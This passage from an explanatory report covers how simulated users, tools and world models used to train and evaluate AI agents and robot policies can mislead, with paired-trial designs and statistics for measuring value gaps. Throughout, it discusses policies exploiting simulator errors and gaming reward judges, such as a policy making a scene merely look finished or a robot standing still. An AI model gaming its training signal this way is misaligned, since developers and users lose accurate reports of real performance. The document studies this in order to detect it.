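Zhou and colleagues measured how easy simulated customers are for an agent to serve, compared with people. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, to play the customer with the same instructions that the language models receive. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The researchers then ran it on the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, of which 27 were general-purpose and four were specially trained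 to imitate people.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%, an overestimate of about 14 points. Simulated customers based on the four specialised models made the agent look worse than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

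To compare behaviour, the researchers counted features of the customers' messages in four areas: style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature, with a value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the similarity score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

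Another measure sorts tasks into five levels of difficulty, takes the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and averages the differences. A sixth measure compares the ratings that models and people gave after the conversations. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six measures, with the success-rate error converted to a similarity. Comparing the groups of people with each other gave an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

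In one transcript, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent pointed out that a booking did not match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. The person doing the same task refused to confirm the changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation".

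A simulated user can behave unrealistically and still give a roughly accurate success rate. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for style, but its average error in success rates was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. A developer who only wants to estimate the success rate may not need a simulated customer that writes like a person.

Making simulated users' behaviour more realistic is also difficult. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave less information at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. The error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

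The same study tested a language model as a judge. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's range, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded. Because a judge can be lenient about the quality of a conversation but not about its result, developers need to test it on the particular question their reward depends on.

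The database check has limits too. Human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that it marked as failures. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the benchmark, which has known faults, but the customers can also be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

The participants were also playing a role, with no real flight at stake. A language model screened their conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which the participant followed the instructions well enough, which may have removed some of the more difficult customers. The difference from an airline's real customers could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

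Nobody trained an agent in this study, so it measures evaluation bias, not exploitation. Because people talked to only one agent, the study also can't show whether simulated customers would rank two agents in the wrong order, which is the kind of error that misleads training.

### Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with people

Suh and colleagues did train against simulated users. They trained separate copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with different users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. All the main simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, this model only received the role-play prompt described above. For another version, SFTUser, the researchers first trained the model to predict the user's messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real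 chats with ChatGPT models.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. Participants saw both replies side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. A win rate of 50% means people had no preference.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-played user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
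| Trained with SFTUser, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser, against the one trained with the role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

In tests with the role-played user, training with that user raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people noticed no improvement. Faults in the judges alone can't explain the difference, because the researchers used the same judges to train the assistant that people preferred.

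Exploitation may not explain this result. The assistant trained with SFTUser scored 88.7 with the role-played user, which it had never trained with, and the assistant trained with the role-played user scored almost the same, 88.5. If the second assistant had learned tricks that worked only on its own simulated user, it would probably have scored higher there than the first. The role-played user may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the two assistants, or to teach the skills that people valued.

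When SFTUser was the simulated user, the assistant trained with the role-played user scored 72.9, 12 points more than the untrained assistant, and the assistant trained with SFTUser scored 82.5. The gap between the two trained assistants was nearly the same with another simulated user, fitted to later conversations with other ChatGPT models. The assistant trained with the role-played user had gained 20 points when tested with that user, so about 8 of those points disappeared with more realistic users. This loss could come from exploitation or from a lack of practice with difficult replies, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

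The human study can't separate them either, because it measures which of two replies people prefer, while the simulator uses a judge's score for a conversation. Measuring the value gap would require the same judges to score conversations between people and each assistant, before and after training.

It is also unclear how much of SFTUser's advantage came from imitating people throughout the conversation, because its training conversations began with real first messages from WildChat, while the simplest role-played user wrote its own. The researchers tested the effect of these first messages on WildBench, a set of real users' requests for which language models score the responses with checklists. Giving the role-played user real first messages raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55.4% to 59.9%. Adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%, and the assistant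 trained with SFTUser reached 68.4%. Realistic first messages therefore account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Using newer models to role-play the user, including one with 32 billion parameters, gave no statistically significant improvement in the trained assistant. Increasing the size of SFTUser from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help. This may be because the larger model could learn more from the real conversations SFTUser was trained on, while the role-played user was not trained on any.

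SFTUser could still be exploited. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may change so much during training that its conversations move outside the data, where the simulated user is unrealistic and the assistant can benefit from the simulated user's errors. They did not measure this risk.

### Virtual Taobao

Researchers were fitting simulated customers to logs before large language models made role-play easy. The best-known example is Virtual Taobao, a simulator that Shi, Yu and colleagues described in *Virtual-Taobao* (2019). The policy ranked products when a customer searched on Taobao, a Chinese online shop owned by Alibaba. Testing each new policy on real shoppers would have been costly, so the researchers built the simulator from the records of hundreds of millions of customers.

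One part of the simulator generated customers and their searches, and another generated their reactions, such as buying something, turning to the next page or leaving. The simulator learned by adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish simulated from recorded behaviour and the simulator is trained to make this harder.

They also expected the policy to overfit to the simulator. Its action was a list of weights for different product features in the ranking, and the training method reduced the reward when these weights were larger overall than in most of the recorded actions. This kept the policy away from extreme rankings that no real customer had seen. The limit was only partial, because a policy can still combine moderate weights in a way that never occurs in the logs, and the simulated customers may react wrongly to that combination too.

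In online tests with real customers, policies trained in Virtual Taobao did better than policies trained with conventional supervised learning, so the simulator was good enough to be useful. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement in simulation carried over to real customers, or how much the limit on actions contributed.

### When the reply is right and the database is wrong

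When an agent cancels an order, a simulated tool has to write a convincing reply, and it may also have to return the item to stock, issue a refund and add an entry to the log. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested whether language models can work out such changes. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the real code to get the correct results. Seven models received the complete data before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the data.

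The models correctly left the data unchanged for 97.5% to 100% of calls that changed nothing, but got the complete result right for only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. With a single change, accuracy ranged from 36% to 72%, depending on the model. With five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time, and many predicted no change at all.

The models reproduced replies much more accurately than data. GLM-5, for example, reproduced the exact reply in 81.7% of the calls that changed data, but the exact data in only 21.3%. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes came with a perfect reply. An agent reading such a reply would see no sign of the error, and a judge reading the transcript might reward the agent.

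A result is scored as wrong if any field is wrong, so a log entry with the wrong time counts the same as a missing refund. Some of these times come from the computer's clock, and no model could predict them from the information provided. The models also ran without extended reasoning in the main tests. But they had advantages that Simia's simulator lacks. They could see the current data and the code, and each test covered a single step, so there were no earlier mistakes to carry forward.

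The size of the data also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in simple text games. A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the database in ordinary code, as τ-bench does, and using a language model only to simulate the customer.

Liu and colleagues show that errors an agent could exploit are common, but they trained no agents in the faulty simulators, so their results don't show whether agents find these errors.

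### Gains in running software

Agents trained by Simia improved in working software despite the many lost changes. Li, Inan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate simulated runs of office tasks, then gave it 64 updates of reinforcement learning in which o4-mini simulated the software and judged the results. They tested the agents in OfficeBench, where the documents, calendars and emails are real files and programs check the results.

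| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in OfficeBench | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulator gave better results than training in OfficeBench itself. The researchers suggest that this was because the simulator's error messages were more helpful. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting, OfficeBench returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator's message said that the time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the booking. The simulator's message did not match what OfficeBench would return, but it helped the agent learn. However, the differences are only a few points and the results table has no margins of error, so it is clearer that the simulator was usable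 than that it was better than OfficeBench.

For this agent and these tasks, these tests rule out the worst case, in which exploitation cancels out everything useful that the agent learns. As with the two-armed robot in the previous section, they can't rule out a large value gap, because the agent's success rates in the simulator are missing. They also can't show whether the agent would have begun to exploit errors if it had trained for longer.

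Simia's other test of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the same 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 14.7% to 40.1% after imitation and to 42.8% after reinforcement learning. The tools and database were ordinary software, so the agent could not have benefited from invented tool results in this test. But GPT-4.1 played the customers, so the test would probably not have revealed it if the agent had learned to rely on cooperative customers.

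Most of that improvement also came from imitation, which carries less risk of exploitation. An agent that copies simulated runs may learn their mistakes, but it doesn't search for actions that the simulator overrates.

UI-Simulator trains agents entirely by imitation. One model explores the generated screens, another writes down what task the first has completed, and a smaller agent learns to copy the recorded actions. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, this training raised the success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2.3% to 6.3%. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the agent on a similar number of runs from the test sites themselves, it reached only 4.3%. On AndroidWorld, which tests the use of phone apps, training on simulated runs raised another small model from 0% to 8.6%, compared with 4.7% for training on runs from the test environment.

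The success rates are low and much stronger agents exist today, but the comparison shows that varied, invented screens can be better training data than a limited number of real ones. It provides very little evidence about exploitation, because the smaller agent never received a reward from the simulator. The only selection was a filter that discarded runs with invalid actions or with reasoning that didn't match the agent's actions.

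Simia is better suited to testing for exploitation because its agents learned from simulated rewards and OfficeBench can check the results automatically. Running the agents from before and after reinforcement learning on the same tasks in both the simulator and OfficeBench would show whether the value gap grew. Li, Inan and colleagues report the success rates in OfficeBench but do not compare them with the simulator's scores for the same agents.

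## Testing trained policies against outcomes in the target system

A comparison of simulated and real success rates is missing for Simia's agents, though it would take little extra computing. Most of the work is in choosing the policies and arranging the real trials so that the comparison can reveal exploitation.

### The paired trial

The delivery company could test its simulator as follows:

1. Freeze the simulator, including any network that predicts the reward. Scores from different simulators are hard to compare, which was a weakness of Singh's pilot.
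2. Train several policies in it from different random seeds, and save each one at several stages, for example after 100, 300 and 1,000 updates.
3. Add reference policies that did not train in the simulator. These should include the policy that training started from, a simple hand-written controller and a policy that does nothing.
4. Decide what counts as success and what result a policy needs to pass, and write both down before the first real trial.
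5. Run every policy in the simulator and on the street from matched starts, with the same address, parcel and pavement. Put the policies in random order, so that none of them gets all the dry days.

The reference policies show how wrong the simulator is about behaviour that nobody optimised in it. The written rule prevents the company from picking whichever result looks best. Five policies and four possible outcomes give 20 results, and one of them will probably look good by luck.

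*WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, follows much of this design. It fits a world model and a reward model to recorded runs, freezes both, trains a policy inside them and then scores the policy in the physics simulator that produced the runs. The trials therefore take few resources, but the target system is itself a program, and the benchmark tests transfer to a physical robot separately. Other projects measure different parts of this process. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), DayDreamer measured how well real robots learned but did not test the world model on its own, while PCM measured value gaps and how well the model selected policies.

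Starting each simulated trial from the same conditions as a real one makes the comparison more precise, because a start that is difficult in one, such as in front of an awkward kerb, is difficult in the other too. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones. With 50 unrelated starts in each, the measured gap of 10 points has a standard error of about 10 points. Running thousands of unrelated simulations would reduce this only to about 7 points, because the error from the 50 real trials would remain. If the 50 starts are matched and simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 5 points.

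Matching simulated trials to real ones takes care when policies act partly at random. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, gave a robot arm's policy the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot. They also ran the simulation from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square around each real starting position and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any one unlucky grasp.

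### Independent outcomes and staged trials

An independent outcome is a result measured in the target system without using the simulator, its reward predictor or the data used to fit it. Reusing an automatic judge from training can undermine this independence. In *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained in a video simulator while the language model GPT-4o judged from the generated images whether the robot had succeeded. If GPT-4o had also judged the real trials, a policy that had learned to make a scene look finished could have been scored as successful in both settings without completing the task. *World-Gymnast* instead tested the policy on AutoEval, a public test station with real robot arms and its own models for recognising success. Those models can also be wrong, but the policy had not trained against their errors.

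Street trials stop being an independent test once the company uses their results to refit the simulator or choose a policy. After refitting the simulator, it needs new trials to test the refitted version. If it runs 20 saved policies on the street and keeps the best, that policy's score is probably too high, as the highest simulated score was, for the reasons Smith and Winkler give. New trials of that policy alone remove this error.

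Real trials can also do damage, and a policy that exploits the simulator may look excellent until its first real trial. The company should therefore start with a padded robot driving slowly in a yard, where failures are likely to do little harm. It can then move to a closed street, where a person holds a stop button, and after that to a few supervised deliveries. It should decide beforehand which events end a stage. Every time the supervisor steps in should count as a failure, or the supervisor's skill will hide the policy's faults.

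The early stages can be short, because large errors show up quickly. A policy that tips over half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. If a policy tips over one time in ten, about 29 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

Sharma and colleagues ran their policy in the simulator before using it on hardware, partly to check that it was safe to test. This check is useful but limited, because it finds only the failures that the simulator predicts, and training has already taught the policy to avoid those. It works better for policies trained elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to images of a robot's workspace and generating video of what its policy would do. The simulated robot touched a human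 hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

### Five policies and how to compare them

The table shows invented results for the delivery company. The reward for a trial is 1 if the parcel arrives on time without a fall or any help, and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its success rate.

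| Policy | Updates in the simulator | Success in the simulator | Success on the street | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Starting policy | 0 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Trained policy, saved early | 100 | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Trained policy, saved later | 300 | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Trained policy, final version | 1,000 | 92% | 50% | 42 points |

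The *value gap* shows how far each forecast is wrong, but a company choosing a policy also needs to know whether the simulator puts them in the right order. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ policies, and $d_i$ for the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the order of the table, the differences are 0, 1, 2, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is $1-84/120=0.3$.

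One can also count *value inversions*, the pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Five policies form ten pairs, and four of them are inverted. The simulator ranks the final version above the starting policy and both earlier versions, and the version with 300 updates above the one with 100. The last mistake would lose the company only 2 points, but the rank correlation does not reflect how small that loss is.

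The *loss from choosing the policy with the highest simulator score* is the true value of the best policy minus that policy's true value, here $66-50=16$ points. The company would have done better to keep the starting policy.

Robot researchers often report *mean maximum rank violation*, which also takes the size of mistakes into account. Choromanski and colleagues define it as the average, over all policies, of the largest difference in real success rate among the inversions each policy belongs to. A policy that belongs to no inversion counts as zero. For the five policies, the values are 0, 6, 16, 14 and 16 points, which average 10.4 points, or 0.104.

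The other common measure is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. It is 0.17 here. But if the company had tested only the first three policies, both correlations would have been 1, with no inversions and no loss, because the simulator's flaws show up only in the policies that trained in it longest.

### The gap as training continues

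The company should plot the value gap against the number of updates. In the table, the gap stays at 4 points for the first 100 updates and then climbs to 42. A gap that stayed at 4 would suggest bias, as with the easy simulated customers earlier, and the company could correct it by subtracting 4 points from each forecast. A rising gap points to exploitation, as with the exploited simulated customers, because part of the simulated improvement does not occur with real customers.

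The gap between a policy's simulated and real scores after training can be misleading without the gap before training. Suppose a simulator scores the starting policy 15 points too low, and training then adds 15 points to the simulated score by exploiting the simulator's errors. The final gap is zero, so someone who tested only the finished policy would conclude that the simulator was accurate.

A rising line can have other causes. The gap can change because the policy's real success rate changes, since a simulator may be more wrong about weak policies than about strong ones. The baseline in *DreamTrue* was. Comparing the policy with a reference policy that has a similar real success rate helps rule this out. In the table, the hand-written controller and the final version do about equally well on the street, but the simulator overrates the first by 4 points and the second by 42.

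The simulated scores should also come from new rollouts. The highest score during training is partly due to luck, so using it would show a value gap between the simulator and the target system even if the simulator were perfect. Several training runs are necessary too. If the gap widens in one run out of five, the simulator has an error that some policies learn to exploit, and the average over all five runs would understate how bad the result can be.

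### How many trials are enough

So far, we have treated the street success rates as known exactly, but in practice the company has to estimate them from trials. If a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method). Badithela and colleagues say that most robot studies use about 20 to 40 trials. With 12 successes in 20 trials, which is also a 60% success rate, the interval widens to between 39% and 78%.

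Comparing two policies takes many more trials. The company needs about 350 unpaired trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%. Fifty trials of each would not reliably distinguish the early version in the table from the starting policy.

Serious exploitation is easier to detect. With 50 street trials per policy and unlimited simulation, the change in the gap between simulated and street results from one policy to the other has a margin of error of about 20 points. This is enough to detect a rise from 4 to 42 points, but not one from 4 to 9. A small study that finds no widening therefore rules out only the worst cases, and it should report its margin of error.

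A few hundred trials can't rule out rare accidents. Even 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean ten accidents a day for a fleet making 1,000 daily deliveries. A single failure in the 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

Repeating trials of one policy does not measure how much results vary between training runs. In *World-Gymnast*, each policy made five sets of ten attempts at each task, and the published margins describe the variation between sets. Another policy trained the same way might do better or worse. Singh's pilot and main study, for example, found very different fall rates for policies trained in the same simulator.

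When real trials are scarce, choosing them well can help. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies methods that use earlier results to pick the next camera viewpoint, table height or object position, with a budget of 100 real trials. But trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so their plain average doesn't estimate the policy's ordinary success rate. Estimating that rate from these trials requires a statistical model.

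### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still reduce the number of real trials. In *prediction-powered inference*, the company runs $N$ simulated trials, then another $n$ trials both in the simulator and on the street from matched starts. Let $f$ be a simulated result and $Y$ a real one. The estimate of the policy's value is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

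One way to estimate a policy's success rate in the target system is to take its success rate in the simulator and add a correction. The correction is the real success rate minus the simulated one in a separate set of trials run in both systems. Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 700 simulated deliveries. In another 60 deliveries, run both in the simulator and on the street, it succeeds in 70% of the simulated runs and 55% of the real ones. The correction is −15 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on the street is 57%.

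The estimate is right on average no matter how wrong the simulator is, provided that all the starts are drawn at random from the conditions the company cares about, but its precision depends on the simulator. For real results $Y$ and simulated results $f$, its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/N+\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for the real trials alone. More simulation shrinks only the first term, so the method helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. If real and simulated results vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

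Badithela and colleagues tested how well a robot arm policy trained to put a tomato on a plate would handle about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The robot attempted the task with each object from five positions, with partial credit for a grasp and full credit for completing the task. The researchers built a 3D model of each object from a single image and repeated the attempts in a physics simulator.

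Across 60 objects tested both on hardware and in simulation, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The real scores alone gave a 90% confidence interval with an average width of 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding simulated attempts with 700 more objects narrowed the average width to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed roughly 80 objects to reach that width, so the simulator reduced the hardware testing needed by just over a quarter. For a second, more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth.

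The method did not help with that policy when the researchers used only the three starting positions where the policy usually succeeded. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and no amount of simulation narrowed the interval. Simulated scores distinguished easy positions from hard ones but did not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail.

The 700 additional objects came from online collections of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The statistical guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, which was only roughly true here. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones, which makes matching easier, but the guarantee still depends on that assumption.

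The company has to measure the correction again after optimising a policy. In the table of five policies, a correction measured on the starting policy would be −4 points. Applying it to the final version's simulated score of 92% would give 88%, but the true rate is 50%. Paired trials with the final version would give the right answer, though perhaps with a wide interval. A policy that exploits the simulator's errors may succeed in simulation from nearly every start, leaving little variation in the simulated results to correlate with the real ones.

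### How well video simulators rank robot policies

Developers could skip the real trials if they could trust the simulator's ranking of policies. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that simulated success rates do not always match real ones but are still useful for comparing policies. The evidence that they are useful for comparison is now fairly good.

*PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a video simulator with a real two-armed robot on three tasks, divided into 154 shorter steps such as placing one bowl. For each step, the robot and the simulator started from the same camera images with the same policy and instruction, and three people judged whether each attempt succeeded. The comparison also included Ctrl-World, an earlier video simulator.

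| Task | Real success | *PiL-World* | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 12.0 points for *PiL-World* and 63.2 for Ctrl-World, and both simulators underestimated success on every task. Ma and colleagues fitted their simulator to both failed and successful attempts. Its success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the real ones across the three tasks and several saved versions of the policy.

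Choromanski and colleagues ran a larger study, comparing eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five two-armed tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials. People scored the generated videos. The simulator, based on the video model Veo 2, ranked the eight versions accurately, although its success rates were again too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Unfamiliar objects on the table had the least effect, a new background had more, and having to handle a new object had the most. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else.

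More recent studies report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real evaluations, with policies reacting to the generated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over the same 90 real sessions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002. In that study, however, the simulator generated video from actions the policies had already chosen. The policies could not react to the simulator's mistakes, so the test was open-loop.

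### Why a good ranking may not survive training

These results, like the correlations reported earlier for other video simulators, come from policies that were not trained in the simulator used to evaluate them. Ma and colleagues' policy was trained only on successful demonstrations, and Choromanski and colleagues' policies were trained on a year of remote-controlled robot work. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artefact.

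Another reason so many tests use fixed policies is that real trials are expensive, so researchers reuse the results. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five video simulators on three robot policies and 17 tasks, and took the real success rates from an earlier publication. This is a sensible way to compare simulators, but it can't include newly trained policies because they have no published success rates.

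*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the video simulator now known as WorldGym and, in one test, used a physics program as the target system. The simulator rated actions too low when they came from the policy that had supplied some of its data, and too high when they fell outside that data. It still ranked the tested policies in the correct order.

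This pattern could become a serious problem during training. Jiang and colleagues point out that a policy's actions drift away from the simulator's data as it trains. WorldGym might therefore underrate a policy at first and overrate it later. The policy's simulated score would then rise even if its real performance stayed the same, and the earlier agreement on rankings would not reveal the error.

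A policy trained in a simulator may exploit the simulator's errors, but it can still improve in the target system. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma and colleagues trained a policy inside WorldGym and tested it on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per task. Training raised the policy's success rate from 40% to 58% at opening a drawer, and from 4% to 72% and from 8% to 78% on two tasks that involved moving an eggplant. Its success rate at closing a drawer stayed at 62%. A policy trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator, did better than the WorldGym policy at closing the drawer but worse on the other three tasks. However, the researchers had to use a different reward in SIMPLER because the starting policy so rarely succeeded there.

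WorldGym's errors did not prevent the policy from learning useful skills. But as with *World4RL*, the real success rates alone don't show how large the value gap became.

### When the outcome rewards the wrong thing

Trials in the target system can also mislead if the company measures the wrong result. In his main robot study, Singh trained policies in nine versions of one simulator, the released model and eight compressed copies of it. He had decided in advance to judge them by *physics return*, which is the training reward calculated from what happened in his separate physics model. These are the five versions with the highest return, with two policies trained in each:

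| Version of the simulator | Physics return | Episodes with a fall | Walking scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 16.8 | 37% | 0.610, 0.573 |
| Stored with 16-bit numbers | 15.2 | 39% | 0.600, 0.622 |
| Half of the weights removed | 9.9 | 0% | 0.069, 0.069 |
| Layers cut to half their width | 9.7 | 0% | 0.069, 0.069 |
| A tenth of the weights removed | 9.4 | 38% | 0.249, 0.532 |

The simulators ranked third and fourth were the two most damaged in the study. The policies trained in them had learned to stand still and ignore every command. Ranking by number of falls would have been worse, because these policies never fell and would have come first.

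The fault is in the goal, not the physics model, which correctly showed a robot standing still. Similarly, if a delivery company judged its robots by accidents per day, a robot that never left the depot would rank as the safest.

Singh added the walking score after seeing these results. At each step, it compares the robot's speed and turning rate with the commanded ones:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{speed error})^2+(\text{turning error})^2}{0.25}\right).$$

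A perfect step scores 1, and every step after a fall scores 0. The original authors' policy averages 0.942 and standing still averages 0.069, so the score separates walking from just staying upright. Including a do-nothing policy among the references would have revealed the problem before any training, because its return would have been higher than those of policies that tried to walk.

Changing the measure after seeing the results carries the same danger as choosing among 20 outcomes, and Singh discloses that he did this. For his next study, he fixed the walking score as the outcome before training any policies, and counted a policy as a failure if it scored below 0.15. One simulator in that study produced two policies that fell in 6% and 0% of episodes, but both counted as failures because they scored below 0.15.

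## Checks that need no new trials in the target system

Street trials take time and can damage robots, so the delivery company will want to discard bad simulators before the trials start. It can do some checking with the traces and simulator it already has, and perhaps with an older policy that it knows works.

| Check | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Error many steps ahead | held-out traces | how far long rollouts under recorded actions drift from what happened |
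| Consistency | a relation that must hold, such as position changing at the predicted speed | how badly rollouts violate it |
| Distance from the traces | the traces and the new policy's rollouts | how unfamiliar the policy's situations and actions are |
| Trusted policy | a policy with known results in the target system | whether it does equally well in the simulator |
| Reweighted traces | traces, with the probability of each recorded action | the new policy's value, without using the simulator |

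### Objective mismatch

Developers train a simulator to make the recorded next states probable, but they use it to find actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured its effects. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the running robot HalfCheetah, and used each one to plan actions. Models that gave recordings of expert behaviour a higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states.

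Lambert and colleagues also searched for changes to the last layer of one of the cart models, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood of the validation data fell. The reward dropped from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict well and still lead to poor control, but because they were looking for such a model, it doesn't show how often this happens.

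Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between a model's accuracy and a policy's performance highly nuanced, and cites work in which extra accuracy improves performance less and less.

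Policies trained by imitation show a similar pattern. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared five lines of policies on a low-cost robot arm. Within each line, more training data lowered the held-out error and raised the success rate. Across lines, however, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success. The line with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

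### Error many steps ahead

Held-out traces are better used to run the simulator under the recorded actions for as many steps as the policy will use, and measure the error at the end. If the traces are too short for that, eight steps are much better than one. Singh compared 97 simulators of the ANYmal robot, 57 trained separately and 40 compressed copies. Error at eight steps had a rank correlation of 0.84 with error at 100 steps, compared with 0.32 for one-step error. Among the 57 trained simulators, the one-step correlation was negative (−0.50), because some of them were networks trained only from true states.

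The measurement is easy to get wrong. Singh at one point had 3,200 test trajectories, but they overlapped so much that they amounted to four independent ones. Two short stretches of the recording accounted for nearly all of the largest errors. He also found that the released evaluation code gave the simulator each command one step late, which raised the released model's one-step error by 55%.

A related test, which needs no recorded outcome, starts two copies of the simulator from almost identical internal states, gives them the same commands, and measures how fast the gap between them grows. Singh's networks trained to predict one or two steps amplified small differences, while those trained on eight or more damped them. But a simulator that damps small differences can still settle on a wrong prediction. Of the 17 simulators whose 100-step predictions were worse than a forecast of no change,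 15 did not amplify small differences.

Long rollouts under recorded actions would still miss the delivery simulator's error about the kerb, because the driver never went there.

### Consistency with known relations

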